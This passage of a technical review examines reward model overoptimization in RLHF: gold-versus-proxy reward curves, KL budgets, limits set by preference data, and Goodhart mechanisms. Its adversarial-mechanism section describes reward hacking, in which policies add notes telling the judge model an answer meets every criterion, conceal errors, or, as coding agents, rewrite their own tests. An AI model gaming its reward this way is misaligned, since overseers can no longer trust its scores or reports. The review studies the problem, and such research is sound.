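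In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used simulated training runs with no real decline to measure the false loss that comes from comparing a curve's raw maximum with its end. The false loss was 0.09 standard deviations, and smoothing the curve first cut it to 0.02.

With the smoothed measure, the paper's own experiments showed a plateau in gold reward. The policies and proxies had between one and two billion parameters and came from current open model families, and the gold reward was the average of two reward models with eight billion parameters each. Reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty. In the first run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and across the experiments it never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The proxy reward kept rising, and by the end between 41% and 66% of its rise was unbacked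 gain, meaning a rise without a matching improvement in gold reward.

Best-of-n sampling in the same study showed no downturn up to 256 samples. This is consistent with the original curves, because 256 samples amount to at most about 4.5 nats, and the peak in the worked example above comes at 1,400 samples.

| Study | Optimization | Peak in measured quality | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n; PPO without a KL penalty | Later for larger reward models | Falls |
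| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO and SLiC, weakest penalties | Mostly within the first quarter of the data | Falls, but hardly at all for the largest IPO model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DPO and variants, weak penalty | After 30–40% of the data | Mostly falls |
| Raychev and colleagues | DPO on new stories, 4B policy and Thinking judge | Step 320 of 460 | Falls by about 300 Elo points |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-n up to 256 samples | None in the tested range | – |
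| Wang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Step 370 of 600 in the first run | Stays nearly flat |

Whether true reward falls or flattens probably depends partly on how tightly training constrains the policy. Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty, and the gold reward fell more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. The score being optimized also matters, since Raychev and colleagues' two kinds of judge produced different declines under the same training method. The Thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained on them usually reached a lower peak.

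The newer results on policy size are mixed. Under a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, Raychev and colleagues' two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. These peaks are measured in training steps, so the policies could still have peaked at the same KL divergence if the larger ones moved away from their starting points faster.

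*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning that encourages varied outputs instead of penalizing divergence from the reference policy. At similar divergences, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. A developer therefore can't assume that a divergence that is safe for one policy will be safe for another.

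### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

All of these curves rely on a model to judge quality, and that model may share the proxy's errors. In the riddle, for example, both models scored the definition of a pothole above the correct answer, "A sponge". Judged by gold reward alone, drawing 30,000 samples worked better on this prompt than drawing ten.

Mistakes shared by the proxy and the gold model make optimization look more beneficial than it is. If both overrate long answers, for example, optimization makes answers longer and both scores rise, even though people would see no improvement. The true peak then comes earlier than the measured one, and a plateau in gold reward may hide a real decline. Shared mistakes cannot explain a fall in gold reward while the proxy reward rises, but such a fall could still be misleading if the gold model underrates unusual outputs that people would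 like.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their experiment leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. People can also reward the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Gao and colleagues also list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real training. They report visually similar curves for WebGPT, the web-browsing model, which partly supports their results.

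In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, people labeled the training comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so the judge was not the source of the labels that the policies learned from. The measured curve still rose and then fell as optimization increased. However, GPT-4 may share some biases with the human labelers, such as favoring longer summaries.

Wang and colleagues combined two gold reward models whose scores had a correlation of 0.925. Judges from two other model families agreed with the combined gold reward on about 85–87% of the pairs where they chose a winner. These checks support the gold reward more strongly on ordinary outputs than on heavily optimized ones. The 0.925 correlation was measured on outputs that the policies produced before reinforcement learning, when even the proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. The two gold models also belong to the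 same series, Skywork-Reward-V2, so they are more likely to share errors.

Raychev and colleagues are more cautious about their own gold judge. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, so this is little evidence of how reliable the judge is on text from an optimized policy. At the highest-rated checkpoint of one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person reading the whole collection would. The researchers also had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the policies with the higher gold ratings in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to confirm the gold judge's ranking. They did not use the larger model to check the decline after the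 peak.

The most direct reply to the objection comes from a 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, which predates the gold-model experiments. People judged summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against one reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. This confirms that human readers can see the downturn, but it does not show where the peak lies for current models. Wang and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues used models to judge quality, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

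## How preference data limit useful optimization

According to Aouad and colleagues, the amount of preference data limits how much optimization can help. The largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the policy's KL budget, the maximum divergence allowed. More optimization can help while K is well below log M, but past that range further gains require more data.

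### A simplified model of preference data

The formula comes from a model with a fixed set of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible, meaning that it is a candidate answer, with probability p, regardless of its reward. Labelers compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt that will come later.

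The reference policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The gain Δ is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus μ. The optimized policy can use the comparison results in any way, so the limits below apply however a developer fits the reward model.

### Two limits on the gain

The KL budget sets one limit. As shown earlier, the KL-regularized objective can never exceed β log Z. With β = 1, that fact is known as the entropy inequality, and it holds for any function f of the chosen response:

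E[f] under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log(E[exp(f)] under π₀)

Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The left side becomes tΔ, and the divergence on the right is at most K. Because the reference policy chooses without regard to reward, its R follows the original normal distribution, for which the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

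Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This inequality holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms on the right side are equal, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats limits the gain to 2σ, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats.

This is an upper limit, not a prediction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the ideal KL-penalized policy raises the reward it optimizes by exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between it and the reference policy. For the A/B summarizer at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.109 and 0.095 nats, which add up to the 0.20-point rise in its average score.

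The other limit depends on the number of comparisons, M, which involve at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, and choosing such a response gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best admissible response in the data. On average, the data contain at most 2pM admissible responses.

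Let G be the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over all of them, because the largest term is part of the sum. Each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so exp(tG) averages at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

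Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits always apply, so Δ is at most the smaller of the two.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes close to these limits. It selects about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it would rank 774 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the admissible ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. Its gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when both the budget and the data are large. Since log √M is half of log M, the procedure falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. Random labeling errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model do not change the gain's rate of growth, though it may take more comparisons to reach that rate.

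### Why the budget should grow like log M

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). A much smaller K leaves some of the available gain unused, while a much larger one cannot raise the ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. With ten times as many comparisons, K would rise by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, this means increasing n in proportion to M.

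The recommendation does not give a developer a stopping point. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the constructed procedure runs out of data at about half of log M, so the theory is also compatible with n growing only in proportion to √M.

The theory also does not predict that gold reward will fall under heavy optimization. If the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, then in this model the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward for every policy. Optimizing too hard therefore wastes effort but does not lower gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy uses its data less well than this ideal one.

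### The experiment

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter reference policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000.

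The reference policy then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers varied n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tested reweighting in place of best-of-n. Reweighting gives every sampled response a weight proportional to exp(r/β) and so approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy. In some runs they randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

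They fitted the peak gains with a + b·f(M), using four functions for f and choosing a and b separately for each. The table gives R², the share of variation each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
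| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they support √log M over log M much less strongly. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two were statistically indistinguishable in all four settings, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and exact labels, √log M fitted better by a small but significant margin.

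The two forms are hard to separate because they have nearly the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If both curves start and end at the same points, they differ at the midpoint by only about 4% of the total rise.

Returns from additional preference data diminish quickly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Doubling the dataset from there raises √log M by less than 3%, and multiplying it by 1.4 again would take roughly 60 billion comparisons, which would cost about $60 billion at a dollar per human label. These figures describe the theoretical ceiling. The gain in the fitted curves need not grow by the same factor, because the curves include the constant a.

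### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. It implies that comparing two answers provides no information about a third, yet developers train reward models because they generalize to new answers. The experiment depended on this generalization, since none of the 128 test prompts appeared in training. The theoretical model represents generalization only through p, the chance that a response from the data also suits a new prompt. A real reward model could learn a general rule from a few thousand comparisons and apply it to answers that nobody has compared, so the data limit does not strictly apply to it. The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the cause may not be the one given in the proof.

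The experiment also increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, so it can't show whether the gains came from more comparisons or from a wider range of prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The assumption of normally distributed rewards matters less, because the formula fitted well even though gold rewards were skewed toward low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined.

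The experiments again used a gold model instead of human judgments, and they did not train a policy. Reweighting can only choose among responses already in the sample, so with 8,192 of them it cannot move more than 9 nats from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning often moves much further and gains less reward per nat, so a budget that suits best-of-n may be wrong for reinforcement learning, even if both budgets should grow with log M.

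### Whether held-out accuracy predicts robustness

The number of comparisons is only a rough guide to a reward model's quality, because some models learn more from the same data. Developers usually check held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside the training set on which the reward model gives the better answer a higher score. However, held-out accuracy may not predict how well the model holds up under optimization.

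Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling and called the result weak evidence for this idea.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test with reinforcement learning. Their Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 comparisons to reach the accuracy that their Llama proxy reached with 20,000, and the two proxies they used to train policies both scored 79.8%. When they trained a Qwen policy, the unbacked share of the rise in proxy reward was 41% with one proxy and 43% with the other. For a Llama policy, the shares were 61% and 66%. For a given policy, the equally accurate proxies were therefore similarly robust despite the difference in data, but the choice of policy mattered more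 than the choice of proxy. The two proxies also led to different undesirable behaviors in the policies, which could not be predicted from the proxies' accuracy.

In synthetic experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*) found accuracy useful but insufficient for evaluating reward models, because models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how much they were overoptimized. Their conference slides recommend testing on more responses per prompt rather than more prompts when the budget is fixed.

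The choice of test answers can matter even more. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) built 16 accuracy tests from the same mathematics problems and applied them to 14 public reward models. They measured each model's overoptimization as the area between its proxy and gold curves under best-of-n, divided by the area under the gold curve. For one policy, with correctness as the gold reward, individual tests explained from 3% to 94% of the variation in overoptimization.

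The worst test paired correct human solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of machine-written versions of the same solutions, so a reward model could score well by recognizing length or style. The best test used three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models, and counted a success only if the reward model scored every correct solution above every incorrect one. However, the tests that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n were not the best at predicting results after PPO. With only 14 reward models, the ranking of the best few tests may also be partly luck.

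Larger studies show the same difference between sampling and training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and performance in best-of-16 sampling. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar results. Some top scorers did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Neither result is strong evidence about robustness under heavy optimization, because best-of-16 sampling amounts to less than 2 nats of KL divergence and the paper reports the best PPO checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

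Even without overoptimization, a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy usually produces. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Best-of-n uses only the order, so a perfect ranking is ideal for it.

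Evidence from human judgments is more encouraging but limited. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, people voted on answers from language models tuned with different reward models. The reward models' accuracy predicted the tuned models' ratings better than the other measures based on human preferences did. The study compared finished models, so it does not show how further optimization would have changed them.

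A reward model's accuracy is an average over all answers, but strong optimization favors the few with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model is wrong only on the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs. Those outputs appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so the errors barely affect accuracy. But if 1,000 outputs are sampled, the highest-scoring one comes from that group 63% of the time.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking at the top scores gives a better warning than ordinary ranking accuracy. They examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. They measured whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was better than average on half the data, and whether limiting n improved the results on the other half. Their measure ranked a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time,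 compared with 97.2% for ordinary ranking accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accuracy was a good warning sign in practice, but the comparison rests on few failures because limiting n helped in only nine of 130 tests. In one of the paper's simulations, true reward began to fall even though ranking accuracy was 82.8%. With 32 responses per prompt, neither measure could detect an error confined to the top 0.1%.

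## Why true reward stalls or falls

Optimizing an imperfect proxy can go wrong in several ways, and not all of them make true reward fall. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several may operate at once in a real training run.

### Selecting for noise

In the regressional mechanism, optimization selects for random errors in the reward model as well as for quality. Suppose a reward model rates some summaries slightly too high and others slightly too low, at random. The top-scoring summary out of 1,000 is probably good, but the model probably also overrated it.

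Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for normally distributed rewards and errors. Let X be an output's true reward and Z the error, independent of each other and each averaging zero, so that the proxy reward is P = X + Z. Define

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The covariance of X with P is Var(X), and k Var(P) is also Var(X), so X − kP has zero covariance with P. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. X − kP therefore averages zero whatever the value of P, which gives

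E[X | P] = kP

On average, the gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward times k.

If X and Z both have variance 1, then k is one half and P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the proxy gain is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, and the true gain is half that, about 2.3.

| Samples n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | True gain with an error-free proxy |
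|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Because k is always positive, true reward keeps rising as long as proxy reward does. Noisier scores only slow the rise. If the error had three times the variance of true reward, the best of 1,000 would gain 1.6 instead of 2.3. This kind of noise cannot explain the downturns in the measured curves or the plateau in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

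El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether extreme optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the learned reward's error, and that heavy-tailed error can make it harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional mechanism the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. But when the noise is equally large for every output, the correction multiplies every score by the same k and doesn't change which output scores highest. It helps only if the reward model is less reliable on some outputs than on others. For example, if true reward has a variance of 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected true reward of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

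The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's original remark was about this mechanism. The objection is reasonable because no regularity collapses in the normal case, where the same k relates true reward to proxy reward at every level of optimization.

### Leaving the range of the data

In the extremal mechanism, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the relationship the reward model learned no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they found that optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

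For example, suppose the true quality of an answer w hundred words long is w − w²/10, and the training answers run from 50 to 200 words. Over that range, quality rises from about 0.5 to 1.6 in an almost straight line, and a reward model that learns the line will predict that longer answers are better at any length. But true quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000. The formula has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling.

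Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a case where the model is too simple for the relationship it approximates. The terms the model leaves out are small in the observed data but dominate far from it. In a second version, the relationship changes at some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for.

Gao and colleagues expect the extremal mechanism to be the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments. This would fit their finding that larger reward models, which presumably extrapolate better, had a smaller loss term. They did not run an experiment that separates the mechanisms, so this explanation is still an interpretation.

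### Features that accompany quality without causing it

Longer answers may also tend to be better only because including more information both improves an answer and makes it longer. Adding length alone then does not improve an answer, but a reward model can still learn to reward length. Gao and colleagues use this example for the causal mechanism and expect its effect on their curves to look much like that of noise, with part of the proxy gain wasted.

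Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal mechanism more narrowly, requiring that the optimizer's own intervention break the link between the proxy and the goal. When an optimizer only selects among existing options, they class mistakes about causes as regressional or extremal. By this definition, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning may differ. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the reference policy wrote without regard to the score, and the longer answers are still more informative on average. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad its answers with text that adds no information. True reward then stalls, or falls if the padding annoys readers.

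By this argument, reinforcement learning should yield less true reward than best-of-n for the same proxy gain. Gao and colleagues observed this early in training, but reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak, so the causal mechanism probably wasn't the main one in their experiment.

### Manipulating the score

In the adversarial mechanism, an agent with its own goals acts on its knowledge of the measure. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people supposedly collected by breeding cobras. A language model might include in its answer a note to the judge model that the answer meets every criterion.

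In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not extrapolate to models capable of them. Models have since become capable of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists manipulated judges, concealed errors and coding agents that rewrite their own tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

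"Some Comments on 'Goodhart Taxonomy'" objects that the adversarial category is very broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined in terms of statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe adversaries as working through the other three mechanisms. In practice, an adversary differs in how quickly it finds an error. Random sampling may almost never find a rare flaw in a judge, but a policy that can reason about how the judge works may find it in a few attempts.

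### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually does harm. In the paper's model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources restrict how much of everything is possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the optimizer pushes the proxy toward its highest possible value.

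If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being and shifts resources evenly from those two to the others:

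| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because revenue and engagement are scarce and take few resources to increase. Once all four attributes reach 5, adding another unit of revenue takes more resources than adding a unit of any other attribute. The proxy doesn't account for this, so the optimizer continues.

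In this example, true utility cannot fall below 14.1 because the omitted attributes stop at zero. The general theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Utility will drop below any chosen level if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, provided the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs for every attribute are enough to meet it, along with some technical conditions.

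Some of these premises fit language models well. An answer has limited space and a reader has limited patience, so words spent on reassurance are not available for caveats. Other premises fit less well:

- A reward model reads the whole answer and may give some weight to every quality, whereas the theorem needs a proxy that ignores at least one completely. Factual accuracy comes close when the reward model has no means of checking the facts.
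- Qualities need not compete. If the reference policy's answers are both unclear and inaccurate, training can improve both.
- A bad summary has only limited room to get worse. The conclusion that losses are unbounded suits systems that act in the world better than it suits systems that write summaries.
- The theorem concerns the end of optimization, and developers stop earlier.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that every proxy gain is a true gain if the optimizer must hold the omitted attributes constant and the proxy correctly values the rest. Regular updates to the proxy can prevent harm too, as long as the optimizer wastes no resources and people revise the proxy before the world has changed too much.

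### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption about resources and ask whether a proxy can be safe under any optimization. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choices are fixed in advance, but becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Switching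 to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

Their main theorem generalizes the example. A policy's average reward is a linear function of its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore rises fastest along one direction in the space of visit counts. Let **a** be that direction for the proxy and **b** for the true reward, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. A small step along **a** − **b** changes the proxy at a rate proportional to 1 − cos θ and true reward at a rate proportional to cos θ − 1. Unless the two directions coincide, the first rate is positive and the second is negative, so the step raises the proxy and lowers true reward.

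A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. When the available policies include an open set, meaning that from some policy a small move in any direction leads to another available policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally. Considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum doesn't help, since those also include an open set.

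Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. On a line, a linear function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as equals, so no proxy can be partly right.

Text generation fits the setting in principle, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. But the open-set premise is doubtful. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open region of all possible policies. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but that is no reason to think a real reward model is unhackable.

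The definition of hackability is a more serious limitation. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safety under unlimited optimization, but it does not imply that true reward will fall.

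*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy that correlates with true reward ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The definition also excludes much of what researchers call overoptimization, because a policy whose true reward has peaked and begun to fall would count as hacking only once it had lost its entire gain.

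### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of visit counts to explain when ordinary training starts to lower true reward. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Training moves a point through this solid, and the paper assumes that the point roughly follows the steepest ascent of the proxy.

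Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are 60° apart. Inside the solid, the point moves in the proxy's direction, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60°, or 0.5, to true reward. Eventually the point hits a face and has to slide along it. Suppose the face runs at 60° to the proxy's direction, on the side away from true reward. Each unit of distance now adds only 0.5 to the proxy. The path is 120° from the direction of true reward, so each unit changes true reward by cos 120°, or −0.5. If the proxy had been only 20° from true reward, the path along the face would have been 80° from true reward, which would have kept rising slowly.

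The proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks with every new face, and the path turns further from the proxy's original direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues. This suggests a stopping rule. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain along the steepest direction. In the example, the gain at the face is 0.5 times the steepest gain, which is below sin 60° (0.87), so training stops there. With an angle of 20°, the threshold is 0.34 and training continues.

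Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made proxies of varying accuracy by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops optimization when any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

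For a single prompt, the solid for a language model has one corner for each possible output. The theory still explains why the path bends, but its guarantee of an initial rise means little, because the reference policy gives almost every possible text a probability near zero and so starts extremely close to many faces. Training algorithms such as PPO also do not follow steepest ascent in this space, since they mostly adjust outputs that the policy already produces. The stopping rule needs an upper limit on θ, and it gives no protection if the assumed limit is too small. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers built their proxies and is not an estimate for reward models.

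### Very large spaces of outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to remain safe when a very capable agent maximizes it. A policy chosen without any information is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. A capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward can do far worse, because it may rearrange the world for a goal that nobody holds. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two cases.

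Their bound is the product of two factors:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the agent probably can't bring about the outcome that the proxy ranks highest. It goes down the ranking until it reaches one it can bring about, which takes about 1/p steps, so the proxy has to be right about all of those outcomes.

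For example, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward is about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. Each choice in a comparison carries at most one bit, so the choices in 300,000 comparisons carry at most 300,000 bits. But developers build reward models from pretrained language models, which have already learned a good deal about human preferences from much larger amounts of text, and that information also counts toward the bound. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger requirements for an agent that maintains software, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, but these are rough guesses.

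The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes with identical values. The same bound then holds, with p as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but this depends on how broad the groups are. If one group contained every outcome in which the software works and nobody has tampered with its tests, an agent could probably reach it in most environments, and the factor 1/p would be close to 1.

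The factor also disappears if the outcome is only the text of an answer, because a policy can produce any given text with certainty, making p equal to 1. The result therefore has little bearing on best-of-n sampling of summaries. It is more relevant to agents whose reward depends on distant consequences that neither they nor their designers fully control.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help even when the proxy contains very little information. The agent maximizes the KL-regularized objective with β = 1/λ, measuring divergence from a harmless starting distribution. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the best uninformed policy, provided that the harmless policies are not always equally good. They call this constraining capability, although λ changes only how hard the agent pursues the proxy, not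 what it knows about the environment. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it or how much it would improve the result.

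## What a KL penalty buys

Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy, where they hope the reward model is accurate. In the most direct test of this, the penalty improved gold reward no more than stopping training early would have, though it may have other benefits.

### How closeness limits error

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal version of the hope. Let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on output y. Applying the entropy inequality to t × h, for any positive number t, gives

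E[h] under π ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log(E[exp(th)] under π₀)) / t

The logarithm depends only on the reference policy, so the KL divergence is the only term on the right-hand side that training changes. If the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs, a policy that stays close enough to the reference will also have a small average error. The bound guarantees nothing when the error is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(th) is then infinite.

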